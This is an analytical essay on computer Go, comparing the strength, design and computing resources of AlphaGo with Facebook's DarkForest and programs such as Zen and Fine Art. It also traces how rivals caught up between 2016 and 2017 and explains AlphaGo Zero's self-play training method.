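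These ratings are approximate, and a gap of 100 points between two versions is weak evidence that one is stronger. The version without a value network is rated 239 points above the version without rollouts, so it should win about 80% of their games. It won 61%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 80 points. Most of the 239-point gap came from games against other programs. Against Crazy Stone, the version without a value network won 98% of its games and the version without rollouts won 74%. Some pairings also had very few games. The policy network alone won 8% of its games against Crazy Stone and all of its games against Zen, but the margin of error on the Zen result extends down to 65%.

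### The version closest to DarkForest

AlphaGo without its value network had the same main components as DarkForest: a network trained on human games, a tree search, and rollouts to judge positions. It still won 98% of its games against each of the commercial programs Zen and Crazy Stone. When those programs received four handicap stones, it won 67% against Zen and 53% against Crazy Stone. DarkForest at best matched Zen in games without a handicap.

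If DarkForest was as strong as Zen and Crazy Stone, its rating on DeepMind's scale would be about 1,900, roughly 500 points below AlphaGo without a value network. The gap could be larger, because DarkForest held 5 dan on KGS, while the highest rank Zen and Crazy Stone had reached there was 6 dan. One rank is about 230 points, which would widen the gap to about 750. It could also be smaller, because Zen ran on 64 processor cores in the January tournament, where darkfmcts3 had a winning position against it, but on only 8 CPUs in DeepMind's tests. If the extra hardware made Zen one rank stronger, the gap would shrink to about 300.

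Nobody played the two programs against each other, so the estimate depends on Zen and Crazy Stone as intermediaries. These ran on different hardware, with different time limits and possibly in different versions. Silver and colleagues warn that the version of a program that earned a KGS rank may differ from the commercial one. A plausible range is 300 to 750 points, and even 300 points is more than one amateur rank.

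On this estimate, three steps separate DarkForest from the program that played Fan Hui. AlphaGo without a value network is about 500 points stronger than DarkForest, the value network adds 474, and moving from one machine to the large cluster adds 250. Taking the steps in a different order would change their sizes, as the ablations show, but they help explain the result in London. Fan was rated 2,908 on DeepMind's scale. AlphaGo on one machine without the value network was rated 2,416 and would be expected to win about one game in 18 against him. Even if the cluster had added its full 250 points to that version, it would be expected to win only about one game in five. DeepMind very probably needed the value network to win the match, although the scale's position relative to human players is based on only ten games.

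### The shared idea

The central idea in both programs was to guide the search with a deep network trained on expert moves, and this explains much of their strength. Without its policy network, AlphaGo's rating fell to within 200 points of Zen and Crazy Stone. But the policy networks explain little of the difference between DarkForest and AlphaGo, because Facebook's was about as good as the one DeepMind used in its search.

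Both laboratories tested their networks without search against Pachi. AlphaGo's match network won 55% of its games when Pachi ran 400,000 simulations per move, and darkfores2 won 73% when Pachi ran 100,000. In Facebook's tests, darkfores2's rating lead over Pachi fell by about 320 points when Pachi went from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations. At the same rate, a further increase to 400,000 would reduce the lead by about 190 more points, and darkfores2 would win about 47% of its games. This estimate is rough because the laboratories ran different versions of Pachi and further increases in search usually bring smaller gains, but it suggests that the networks were close in strength.

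Tian thought that training his network to predict the next three moves had made it about as good as the one DeepMind had improved through self-play. That claim is a little generous, since DeepMind's network did better against Pachi, but AlphaGo didn't use that network in its search.

The two programs' networks were similar in strength, but AlphaGo gained more from searching. DeepMind's search, still without a value network, raised its policy network's rating from 1,517 to 2,416, a gain of about 900 points. Facebook's search raised its network from 3 dan to 5 dan on KGS, or about 460 points. The difference of roughly 440 points is close to the 500-point gap estimated above by comparing both programs with Zen and Crazy Stone. The two estimates share some data but use different methods, and under both, the remaining gap comes from the search and the rollouts.

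### Priors, timing and the value network

AlphaGo's search differed from DarkForest's in three main ways. It used the network's probabilities as priors for all moves, ran the network on a position only after about 40 visits, and didn't wait for the network's output.

Tian considered priors more flexible than his own method of keeping only the top three or five moves. His example was Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game of the Korean champion's match against AlphaGo in March 2016. The move was an unexpected wedge between AlphaGo's stones, and AlphaGo lost the game after it. DarkForest's network ranked the move 31st, so its search would never have considered it. AlphaGo's search could reach such a move, but Tian suspected that a low prior had kept it from exploring the move deeply enough in the time available.

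The rule of 40 visits saves computation for positions that matter. DarkForest ran its network at nearly every pass of the search. Its 44 GPUs made 75,000 passes per move, and at the network's measured speed (128 positions in 0.2 seconds on four GPUs), they could do little more than one evaluation per pass. AlphaGo's policy network took 4.8 milliseconds per position, which allows at most about 8,300 evaluations in five seconds on eight GPUs. AlphaGo without a value network therefore ran its policy network on about a ninth as many positions as DarkForest and still played much better. Tian said that waiting also keeps the search from branching too widely. Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, told him he used the same method.

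Neither laboratory reported testing the priors, the visit threshold or the waiting separately, so the number of points each contributed is unknown. Most Monte Carlo Go programs of the time counted a move's results from other points in a simulated game towards its score, which speeds up learning but introduces errors. Silver and colleagues found that this gave no additional benefit once the policy network supplied good priors.

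Facebook had no counterpart to AlphaGo's value network, and Tian was surprised by how well the network worked. Traditional programs analyse local fights with special code, but DeepMind trained a network on a huge number of game results, and it evaluated positions well without that analysis. Tian took this as a sign that deep networks can split a problem into parts on their own, although he added that researchers had no agreed explanation for it.

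Tian also saw a possible weakness in AlphaGo's value network. It learned from games that networks had played against each other without search, and such networks make elementary mistakes in fights over whether a group lives. If both sides misjudge the same group, the value network can learn a wrong evaluation from the game's result. AlphaGo gave the value network half the weight no matter how many rollouts it had run, so the rollouts couldn't fully correct a wrong estimate. Tian thought this might explain why AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed high for more than ten moves after Lee's move 78. He inferred this from the published method and the game record, without access to the program.

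### Why Tian could not match the rollouts

Rollouts were the only component that Tian tried to copy from DeepMind's paper. Without rollouts, AlphaGo's rating fell by 713 Elo points, more than it fell without the value network, although AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, did not use them. The paper gives the number of patterns in the rollout model (about 69,000 of 3 by 3 points, 32,000 diamond-shaped ones, and 8,000 for the key point inside a captured group) but not the patterns themselves.

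Tian and Zhu built a version with similar patterns that predicted 25.1% of moves in professional games and took 4 to 5 microseconds per move. In February and March 2016, Tian tried again with Tygem games supplied by a student at Fudan University, and the new model predicted about 30% of moves at 6 to 7 microseconds each. Both models were more accurate but slower than DeepMind's, which predicted 24.2% of moves at 2 microseconds each, and neither worked as well in the full program. The first played worse than Pachi's hand-written rules, and Tian reported that the second did not bring his system to AlphaGo's level.

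He concluded that accuracy at predicting expert moves is a poor measure of how well a rollout model judges positions. A rollout has to end with the right groups alive and the right groups dead, and one wrong move at a critical point can reverse the result. But a rollout needs no sense of the whole board. In principle, both sides could settle the local fights one at a time, and the final score would still be a good estimate. The policy network, by contrast, must know when to leave a local fight and take a large point elsewhere.

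At the UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament in Japan in March 2016, Tian discussed the problem with the developers of Zen and Crazy Stone. They agreed that complicated fights required explicit rules to guarantee the right reply at the key moment, because a learned model only makes that reply likely. If a group needs four correct replies in a row to survive, and the model finds each one with a probability of 0.8, it will find all four in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the rollouts. The search will then count the group as dead more often than alive. Both developers said they had spent years collecting such rules and knew no good way to learn them automatically. Tian suspected that DeepMind had similar details it hadn't published.

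AlphaGo's rollouts also repeated moves from the search tree. This technique targets the same weakness, because later rollouts can reuse a correct reply that the search has found. Tian does not discuss this technique in his analysis, so he may have copied the pattern model without the part that made it effective. This explanation is at least as plausible as one based on unpublished rules.

The rollouts can account for only part of the 500 points. AlphaGo with rollouts and search but no networks was rated 1,457. Tian put this version at 3 dan, which he thought very impressive for a single machine because programmers using traditional methods had needed years to reach that level. But it was more than 400 points below Zen, which ran on a sixth as many CPUs. It won 78% of its games against Pachi, a lead of about 220 points, using three times as many CPUs. DarkForest's rollout rules were slightly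 weaker than Pachi's. If the difference carried over to a search guided by a network, better rollouts would explain perhaps 200 points, and some of those would be due to the additional CPUs.

### How new the parts were

After teaching AlphaGo in her reinforcement learning class at Cornell University, Dean (2026) described it in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* as a combination of fairly standard pieces, most of them familiar to her students. The policy network does ordinary classification, the self-play training uses a basic algorithm called REINFORCE, and the value network is fitted by least squares, the method used to draw a line through data points. Tree search had been used in Go since the 2000s. In her view, DeepMind's achievement was to combine these pieces at very large scale with a lot of careful engineering. She largely agreed with a DeepMind engineer who, in the 2017 documentary on the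 Lee Sedol match, called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program".

Even without its value network, AlphaGo was about 500 rating points stronger than DarkForest, although it then had no major part that Facebook lacked. Much of the gap therefore came from how DeepMind combined familiar parts. Tian made a similar point in 2016, when he called AlphaGo a systematic piece of work that one or two small breakthroughs could not have produced.

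Using a value network in the search was new in AlphaGo, but using a policy network was not, because DeepMind had already done so in 2014. Dean's claim that the new idea was to plug learned networks into the search is therefore only partly right. DeepMind's smaller 2014 network won 11% of its games against Pachi, and Dean mistakenly gives this as the winning rate of AlphaGo's imitation network before self-play training raised it to 85%. A rise from 11% to 85% would be about 660 Elo points, but the self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the network it started from, which implies a gain of only about 240 or a little more. Tian thought that reinforcement learning, which mainly supplied games for the value network, had played a smaller part in AlphaGo than people imagined.

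### Computing power

DarkForest used more GPUs during play than single-machine AlphaGo and had more time per move. Multiplying GPUs by seconds gives 572 GPU-seconds per move for DarkForest and at most 40 for AlphaGo, a ratio of at least 14. DeepMind didn't say which GPUs it used, but the speeds of GPU models from that period didn't differ by anything near a factor of 14. The hardware used during play therefore can't explain why AlphaGo was stronger on one machine.

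DeepMind also measured how AlphaGo's strength grew with hardware, at two seconds per move.

| GPUs | CPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

AlphaGo's gains from extra GPUs shrank quickly after the second. Going from 8 GPUs to 64, more than DarkForest's 44, added only 47 rating points, although the 64-GPU version also ran fewer search threads. Hardware mattered more in the comparison with commercial programs. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* points out that the headline ratings don't show this variation, and that even the smallest AlphaGo had a GPU, while Crazy Stone had none and slightly fewer CPUs. AlphaGo was rated about 250 points above Crazy Stone with one GPU and 961 points above it with eight. The 250-point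 figure is approximate because the two programs had different thinking times.

AlphaGo's CPUs may have given it an advantage. With eight GPUs, its rating rose from 2,203 with one search thread to 2,890 with 40. Those 40 threads could run up to 40,000 rollouts a second, while DarkForest ran about 5,800. Part of this gap was a design choice. Tian and Zhu measured 16,000 rollouts a second on a single machine with 16 threads when the search didn't wait for the network, but their distributed program ran at about a third of that speed because every new position had to go through a GPU first. This design was the main reason DarkForest was short of rollouts, and more GPUs only partly made up for it.

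Training DeepMind's three networks took 1,450 GPU-days, not counting the self-play games, or about 26 times as much as darkfores2's basic training run. Most of the extra training brought DeepMind no visible advantage, because its supervised policy network took 1,050 GPU-days and was about as strong as Facebook's.

DeepMind's additional computation made AlphaGo stronger through the value network. Training that network took 350 GPU-days, and training the self-play network that supplied its games took 50. Playing the 30 million games may have taken up to 1,150 more, based on the earlier estimate from the speed of self-play training. The total of up to 1,550 GPU-days would have taken more than a year on Tian's four training GPUs, or about five weeks on the 44 GPUs that ran darkfmcts3. Facebook had enough hardware for one successful attempt by the end of 2015, if its GPUs were comparable to DeepMind's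 and the project could have kept them that long. But DeepMind had also used computation on failed attempts, such as the value network that memorised human games, and Facebook would have needed to know which attempt would succeed.

### Staff and time

On the day of the announcement, Popular Science compared one researcher at Facebook with the 20 people listed on DeepMind's paper. That count leaves out Zhu and the engineers who helped Tian, and it includes people at DeepMind who only managed or advised. The paper credits eight people with designing and building the search, twelve with designing and training the networks, and four with building the system for testing versions against each other. Some people were in more than one group, and Silver and Huang worked on all three parts. At Facebook, Tian did most of this work alone.

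Tian gave three reasons for the gap. AlphaGo was a flagship project of a large team, while DarkForest was one researcher's exploration. At least four or five of AlphaGo's authors had worked on computer Go for years, and he had not. DeepMind had also spent 18 months on its project when he wrote in April 2016, compared with his eight or nine.

The difference in calendar time is the smallest of the three. By Tian's count, DeepMind's team was about a year old when it played Fan Hui, though other accounts put its start some months earlier. DarkForest was eight months old when it entered the January tournament. A few months' head start hardly explains a gap of about 1,000 points. The difference in labour was larger. If DeepMind's core team averaged six people, half its reported peak, it put in about 72 person-months in that first year, while Tian and Zhu together put in about 12. The average of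 six is an assumption, and these figures leave out the help both projects received from other engineers.

Experience probably mattered more than the number of people. Tian says Huang had been Coulom's student and had written two strong Go programs before joining DeepMind. According to Synced, Huang wrote his doctoral thesis on applying Monte Carlo tree search to Go, and Silver had helped introduce the algorithms behind the first programs to reach master level on the small 9 by 9 board. Much of AlphaGo's unexplained advantage lies in this area, in choices such as when to expand a position, how to keep many threads busy, and what a rollout must get right. Newcomers have to learn these things by testing, and DeepMind also had people whose job included building the tests.

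Tian's account calls for some caution, because a competitor has reason to attribute a defeat to the size of the other team. But he gave DeepMind's researchers full credit and listed his own program's faults. His failure with the rollouts also fits his account. In early 2016 he had DeepMind's paper, a network as good as DeepMind's and a working search, but he still couldn't get the published rollout model to work as well in his program. He spent about two months on the attempt alongside other tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the difficulty came from inexperience, a missing detail such as the reuse of tree moves, or too little time.

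## How rival programs caught up in 2016 and 2017

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional with 18 international titles, in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and won four games to one. Each player had two hours, twice as long as in the formal games against Fan Hui, plus three 60-second byoyomi periods. Lee lost the first three games, won the fourth after his move 78, and lost the fifth. Winning 80% of games corresponds to an Elo lead of about 240 points, but with only five games played, AlphaGo's true winning rate against Lee could have been as low as 30%.

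After the match, the AlphaGo team rated this version at 4,500, about 1,000 points above Lee. With a gap that size, Lee would win about one game in 320. Tian pointed out that the rating came entirely from games between versions of AlphaGo, which might share weaknesses that none of them could exploit. DeepMind later published a rating of 3,739 for the same program, which implies that it would beat Lee about 80% of the time.

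### The UEC Cup in Tokyo

Four days after the last game in Seoul, 32 programs met in Tokyo for the UEC Cup, an annual tournament at the University of Electro-Communications. AlphaGo did not enter. *UEC cup 1st day result* (Yamashita, 2016) gives the standings after seven rounds. CGI, a program from a Taiwanese university laboratory, had won all its games. Zen, Crazy Stone and Yamashita's own program, Aya, had each won six. DarkForest had won five, losing to Zen and Crazy Stone. The top 16 played a knockout the next day. Zen won it, and DarkForest came second.

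The two finalists then each played Koichi Kobayashi, a 9-dan professional who had once been the top-ranked player, with a three-stone handicap. Zen won by 4.5 points and DarkForest resigned, according to *Densei matches*, a list of the games in this series. Tian wrote that DarkForest was still three stones weaker than Kobayashi. Its loss with that handicap suggests a larger gap, although one game is weak evidence. Kobayashi was 63 and well past his best, so the gap to Lee Sedol was larger still.

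By then, 15 months after the two papers of December 2014, policy networks had spread to nearly all the leading programs. Tian counted them in six of the tournament's last eight programs, including Zen and Crazy Stone. Yamashita thought that all of the first day's top eight used one, except perhaps DolBaram. Tian partly credited DarkForest's public games on KGS, and he may be right, but AlphaGo got much more publicity. CGI's developers started on their network in December 2015, a few weeks after Tian and Zhu posted their paper and before DeepMind published its own. But one of them, Ti-Rong Wu, said AlphaGo had also inspired the team.

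Adding a policy network also took modest resources. Zen and Crazy Stone ran theirs without a GPU, and Crazy Stone used a single machine with 24 processor cores. CGI had four GPUs. Anyone could download the game records needed for training.

Value networks had not spread to other programs. None of the developers who described their programs on the mailing list that week mentioned one. DeepMind's article was seven weeks old, and each team would have to produce its own self-play games to train one.

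### Zen's value network

In March 2016, Zen's developers, Yoji Ojima and Hideki Kato, announced a partnership with Dwango, a Japanese internet company, which gave them hardware for training networks. Matsuo Lab at the University of Tokyo also helped with development. By July, Zen had reached 8 dan on KGS, two ranks above its level at the time of the AlphaGo paper.

The Zen team added a value network on or shortly before 29 August 2016. That day, yoyoma (2016) relayed the team's announcement from the KGS chat in *Zen19K 8d*, a thread on the forum Life in 19x19. Zen was then running on one machine with four GPUs. By 11 September it held 9 dan, the highest rank on KGS, and its rating graph was above the level corresponding to 10 dan. The rise of about two ranks is close to what AlphaGo lost in DeepMind's ablation without its value network. The comparison is rough, because the Zen team may have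 improved other parts in the same weeks and the 9-dan account accepted fewer handicap games.

Zen's results against professionals are the best record of its progress. Most of the games below come from computer-go.info, which lists matches between people and programs. The first two games show Zen's level the year before.

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
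| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | Three stones | Lost |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | Four stones | Won |
| 23 March 2016 | Zen | Koichi Kobayashi, 9 dan | Three stones | Won |
| 23 March 2016 | DarkForest | Koichi Kobayashi, 9 dan | Three stones | Lost |
| 25 July 2016 | Zen | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9 dan | Two stones | Lost |
| 25 July 2016 | Zen | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9 dan | Three stones | Won |
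| 27 July 2016 | Zen | Cho Hye-yeon, 9 dan | Two stones | Won |
| 19–23 November 2016 | Zen | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | None | Won one of three |
| 21–23 March 2017 | Zen | Mi Yuting, Park Junghwan and Yuta Iyama, all 9 dan | None | Won one of three |
| 26 March 2017 | Zen and Fine Art | Ichiriki Ryo, 7 dan | None | Each won its game |
| 12 July 2017 | Zen | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9 dan | None | Won both |

In July 2016 Chou could give Zen two stones and win. A year later he lost two even games to Zen and two to CGI, which he had also beaten in 2016 after giving it two stones.

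In November 2016, Zen lost 2-1 to Cho Chikun, who was 60 and had been widely considered the world's best player in the 1980s. The time limit was two hours each, and Zen ran on 44 processor cores and four GPUs. *Cho Chikun 9p defeats AI DeepZen by 2-1* (Lisy, 2016) describes the games. Zen led through most of the first game but made a mistake in the endgame and resigned. In the second it killed one of Cho's groups and won. In the third it went wrong early and never caught up. Lisy, a European professional who had lost to Zen on KGS in September, thought the program was very close to the top professional level. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional, wrote of the first game in American Go E-Journal's *Computer Go/AI* (2016) that Zen had played a professional-level opening and middle game.

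The endgame was still Zen's weak point in March 2017, when it played the leading players of China, South Korea and Japan at the World Go Championship in Japan. It lost to Mi Yuting and Park Junghwan and beat Yuta Iyama. Morawiecki (2017) noted in *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting* that late in the first game, Zen estimated its chance of winning at 84% when it was two or three points behind. Kato explained that the team had trained the value network for Chinese rules with a bonus of 7.5 points for White, while the championship used Japanese rules and a bonus of 6.5. He had known about the problem but expected it to matter only in very close games. The team adjusted the bonus for the second game, but near the end Zen misjudged which groups were alive and lost a game that spectators thought it was winning.

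In the same discussion, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, another Go programmer, called training a value network the "easiest thing ever in computer go", saying it took two to four weeks of letting a program run in the background. He thought the hard part was getting games with the right data. This matches DeepMind's early failure with human games. DeepMind avoided Zen's difficulty by playing both Fan Hui and Lee Sedol under Chinese rules with the 7.5-point bonus.

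### Fine Art and Crazy Stone

The Chinese internet company Tencent built the strongest of the rival programs, Fine Art (Jueyi in Chinese). A team of 13 researchers developed it in a laboratory that was less than a year old in March 2017, according to TechNode's *Tencent's Fine Art wins Computer Go UEC Cup* (2017). Tencent said that month that Fine Art combined a policy network with a value network, as AlphaGo did, but it's unclear when the program first had a value network.

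Tencent also owned Fox, a Go server that many Chinese and Korean professionals used, so the team could test Fine Art against the best players in the world almost daily. According to Synced (2017), Fine Art started playing there under pseudonyms in August 2016. On 4 September it beat one professional eight times in a row. It began using its own name on 1 November and defeated Jiang Weijie, a former world champion, the next day. Later that month it won one of two games against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, and five of six against Park Junghwan, the best player in South Korea. After 14 February 2017 it won about 90% of its games against national and world champions.

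In March 2017 Fine Art won the next UEC Cup with 11 straight victories, two of them against Zen, as Quartz's *Google's Alpha Go now has a serious game-playing rival* reported. The field of 30 included Crazy Stone and DarkForest, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Throws Computing Muscle Into Go* (2017).

Crazy Stone fell behind the two leaders. It had a policy network by March 2016, and Coulom, in *Crazy Stone*, lists several commercial editions with "DeepLearning" in their names. He seems not to have announced when he added a value network. On 5 June 2016 the program lost an even game on KGS to Hajin Lee, the 3-dan professional who had commented on Fan Hui's games. By 2017 smaller projects had value networks too. *mini-max with Policy and Value network* (Yamashita, 2017) describes one of them, HiraBot, which looked six moves ahead using only its two networks, without rollouts. It won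 96% of its games against its own policy network.

### DarkForest after March 2016

DarkForest kept improving for a few months after the UEC Cup. In July 2016, at a conference in Vancouver, it gave two amateur 6-dan players a two-stone handicap each and beat both. But it lost to two professionals who gave it two stones, and in August it lost to Andy Liu, a 1-dan professional, at the US Go Congress after receiving three stones.

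Facebook released DarkForest's code in June 2016, when the program was already well behind Zen. The release was most useful to people who wanted a strong program to build on. In *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go*, Lee, Kao and colleagues (2017) used it at universities in Taiwan and Japan as the engine of a robot that commented on games for human players. They ran it on seven games that AlphaGo had won against professionals, and it estimated AlphaGo's winning chances at 70% to 80%. In February 2017, DarkForest lost to a 6-dan amateur while running on four recent GPUs with 20,000 search passes per move.

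Facebook did not try to catch AlphaGo with DarkForest. Tian moved on to reinforcement learning in other games and, with his intern Yuxin Wu, won one track of a 2016 competition for programs that play the shooting game Doom from the screen image. Synced reported that their program scored 35% more than the runner-up. Tian then turned to the theory of why neural networks can be trained. Facebook returned to Go in 2018 with a reproduction of a later DeepMind program.

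### Master and Ke Jie

DeepMind published nothing about AlphaGo's strength for most of 2016. Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, an account that soon took the name Master played 60 games against professionals on the servers Tygem and Fox and won all of them. It beat Ke Jie three times and also beat Park, Iyama and Mi. All but one of the games were fast, with 20 or 30 seconds a move. DeepMind confirmed on 4 January that Master was a new version of AlphaGo.

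In May 2017 the same version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0 in Wuzhen, China, and defeated a team of five Chinese professionals. It ran on a single machine with four of Google's neural network processors, while the version that played Fan Hui used 176 GPUs. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition.

### How many months behind

One way to measure DeepMind's lead is to count the months between a public AlphaGo result and a comparable result by another program. Results against professionals are the fairest basis for comparison, because no rival program ever played AlphaGo in a public match.

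| AlphaGo's result | Date | Comparable result by a rival | Date | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat Fan Hui, 2 dan | October 2015 | Zen beat two European professionals in fast games | September 2016 | 11 |
| | | Zen won one of three slow games against Cho Chikun | November 2016 | 13 |
| Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | March 2016 | Fine Art won six of eight games against Ke Jie and Park Junghwan | November 2016 | 8 |
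| | | Fine Art began winning about 90% against champions | February 2017 | 11 |
| Beat professionals 60–0 | January 2017 | Fine Art won 30 of 34 games after giving professionals two stones | January 2018 | 12 |

Zen's September result is the weakest entry. Its four wins came at about 15 seconds a move, which favours programs, and yoyoma rated the two professionals, one of them Lisy, about 200 Elo points below Fan Hui. The November match against Cho is better evidence. After Zen won the second game, the forum user pookpooi (2016) estimated in *Cho Chihoon vs AI(DeepZenGo)* that Zen was about as strong as the Fan Hui version of AlphaGo running on a single machine. A friend of his thought this too low, because Cho was much stronger than Fan. Both estimates suggest that Zen took at most 13 months to match at least the single-machine version.

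Eight months is probably too short an estimate of Fine Art's lag. Its 6–2 score is about as good as AlphaGo's 4–1 against Lee Sedol, but it came in online games, while Lee had two hours per game. In slower games, Zen was still losing to the best players in March 2017, and Fine Art had beaten only Ichiriki. At that pace, the rival programs were therefore probably a year or more behind the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee.

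The last entry relies on the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P*, which reported that Fine Art beat Ke Jie on 17 January 2018 after giving him two stones. A program that wins 88% of its games after giving two stones would almost never lose an even game, so this result is at least as impressive as Master's 60 wins. Master might have done the same a year earlier if DeepMind had tried, in which case the lag would be longer than 12 months.

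At each of the three points, the best rival was about a year behind, including the time when only DeepMind knew the method. After the AlphaGo article was published in January 2016, Zen gained a value network in seven months and played Cho Chikun on nearly even terms in about ten. DeepMind did not describe until October 2017 how it had improved the Lee Sedol version. Tian guessed in 2016 that most of the improvement came from the value network, and he had heard an unconfirmed report that AlphaGo by then relied on it more heavily than on rollouts. Tencent had to find its own improvements but still reached a comparable level in about 11 months.

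### How large the gap was on a given date

The second measure compares the strongest programs at the same time. In DeepMind's tests from before January 2016, single-machine AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by 961 Elo points. This gap is the most reliable because the programs had played each other. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a handicap, and a week later Zen needed three stones to beat Kobayashi. Three stones are worth 700 points if each stone equals one amateur rank, but only about 350 to 450 by DeepMind's measurements of what handicap stones were worth to programs. The difference in strength between Lee and Kobayashi adds to this gap.

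The comparison for January 2017 uses opponents that Fine Art and Master had in common. Fine Art had won 75% of its eight games against Ke Jie and Park in November, which puts it about 190 points above them, though with a wide margin of error. Master won 60 games in a row, which a program with a true winning rate of 95% would do only about one time in twenty, so its rate was probably higher. That would put Master at least 510 points above its opponents and at least 320 above Fine Art.

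By May 2017, Fine Art was winning about 90% of its games, which corresponds to a lead of about 380 points over the champions and puts it at least 130 points behind Master. This doesn't show that Tencent was closing in on DeepMind, because the figure for Master is only a minimum. Master won every game against professionals, so those games can't show how far ahead it was.

DeepMind's own ratings suggest a much larger gap. It rated the Fan Hui version at 3,144, the Lee Sedol version at 3,739 and Master at 4,858. If Master's opponents averaged about 3,500, it was about 1,360 points above them, and nearly 1,000 above Fine Art in the spring of 2017. At Wuzhen, DeepMind said the Lee Sedol version could give the Fan Hui version three stones, and Master was another three stones stronger.

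These ratings and handicaps come largely from games between versions of AlphaGo, which tend to exaggerate gains, so they can't be compared with Zen's KGS rank or Fine Art's winning rate. The two ratings for the Lee Sedol version, 4,500 and 3,739, differ by more than three amateur ranks. Master's 60 straight wins don't settle whether its rating should be high or low. Against players rated 3,500, a program rated 4,100 would win 60 straight games about 15% of the time, and one rated 4,858 about 98% of the time. AlphaGo's lead over rival programs in the spring of 2017 could therefore have been anywhere from about 130 points to about 1,000.

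## Learning from self-play alone and its reproductions, 2017 to 2026

In October 2017, five months after retiring AlphaGo from competition, DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a stronger program that had learned Go from random play without seeing any human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) gave rival teams a method with fewer parts than the one from 2016. A single network replaced the four models that DeepMind had trained for the Fan Hui match, and the program used no rollouts or hand-made input planes, but it needed much more self-play.

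### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and returns a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. Its input contains only each side's stones in the current position and the previous seven, plus whose turn it is. Most of the network is a stack of residual blocks. Each block adds its input to its output, so its layers only have to learn a correction to what earlier layers passed on, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The first AlphaGo Zero had 20 blocks, or about 40 layers, compared with 13 layers in AlphaGo's policy network.

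*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), the paper on Facebook's later reproduction, divides the training system into four parts that run in parallel. The first is a set of self-play workers, which use the current network to play both sides. For each move, the program makes 1,600 passes of tree search, guided by the network's probabilities as in AlphaGo. When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search uses that estimate instead of a rollout. The program records each move's share of the passes. For the first 30 moves, it picks a move at random in proportion to these shares, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move.

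Finished games go into a buffer that holds the latest 500,000. A training worker draws random batches of 2,048 positions from the buffer and changes the network's weights to reduce

$$J = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *z* is the game's result (+1 or −1) for the player to move, and *v* is the network's estimate of *z*. *πₐ* is the share of search passes that began with move *a*, and *pₐ* is the network's probability for that move. The last term discourages large weights *θ*.

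Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the search then spends 25%, 70% and 5% of its passes on them. The middle term of the loss is 1.10. If the network's probabilities had matched the search's shares, the term would have been 0.75, its lowest possible value for those shares. Training therefore moves the network's probabilities towards the shares from 1,600 passes of search, and the next search starts from those better probabilities. If the network's estimate of the game's result was 0.2 and the player to move won, the first term adds 0.64.

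The last part, an evaluator, plays 400 games between the new network and the current one after every 1,000 batches. The self-play workers switch to the new network only if it wins at least 55% of them.

Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt the program in 2026, explained in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* why the search's choices make better training targets than game results. In his example, two nearly equal networks play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 games because of a single better move. Rewarding all the winner's moves, as AlphaGo's self-play stage did, gives training one useful label among about 30,000 moves. The search supplies a separate target for every move, including the loser's.

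Jang pointed out that these targets are worse than the network's own probabilities if the value estimates are bad enough. For example, if nearly all training games end in early resignation, the network can forget how to evaluate finished positions, and the search spreads the resulting errors back up the tree.

After three days of training, the 20-block network won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. A 40-block network, trained for 40 days, reached 5,185 on DeepMind's scale, 327 points above Master, and won 89 of 100 games against it. Without search, this network was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the complete program that beat Fan Hui.

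### What the new network design was worth

DeepMind trained four network designs on the same self-play games to test the effect of design separately from the training method. The designs used either plain convolutional layers or residual blocks, and either separate policy and value networks or one shared network. The design with plain layers and separate networks matched the AlphaGo version that played Lee Sedol.

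Residual blocks added more than 600 Elo points to the program's strength, and using one network for both move prediction and position evaluation added about another 600. Each gain is worth more than two amateur ranks. The shared network predicted moves slightly less accurately but judged positions better. It also produces both outputs in one run, so the search can examine more positions in the same time. DeepMind thought the more important reason for the gain was that learning both tasks together forced the network to find features useful for both.

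The total of about 1,200 points is larger than the 961-point gap between single-machine AlphaGo and Crazy Stone in 2015. The true figure may be lower, because the ratings come from related programs. Even so, much of AlphaGo Zero's advantage over the older versions came from network design, which other teams could easily copy from the paper. Residual networks were already standard in image recognition.

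AlphaGo Zero also weakened the case for imitating experts. DeepMind found that a network trained on human games predicted professional moves better than the self-taught one but played worse. Similarly, the network in Facebook's reproduction agreed with professionals on about 46% of moves early in training, and that rate stayed about the same while the network became much stronger.

### Expert Iteration

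*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), by Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber of University College London, describes much the same training loop under the name Expert Iteration. (Zheng Tian is not the Yuandong Tian who built DarkForest.) The network, called the apprentice, learns to predict the moves chosen by the tree search, called the expert. The network then guides the next search, and the cycle repeats.

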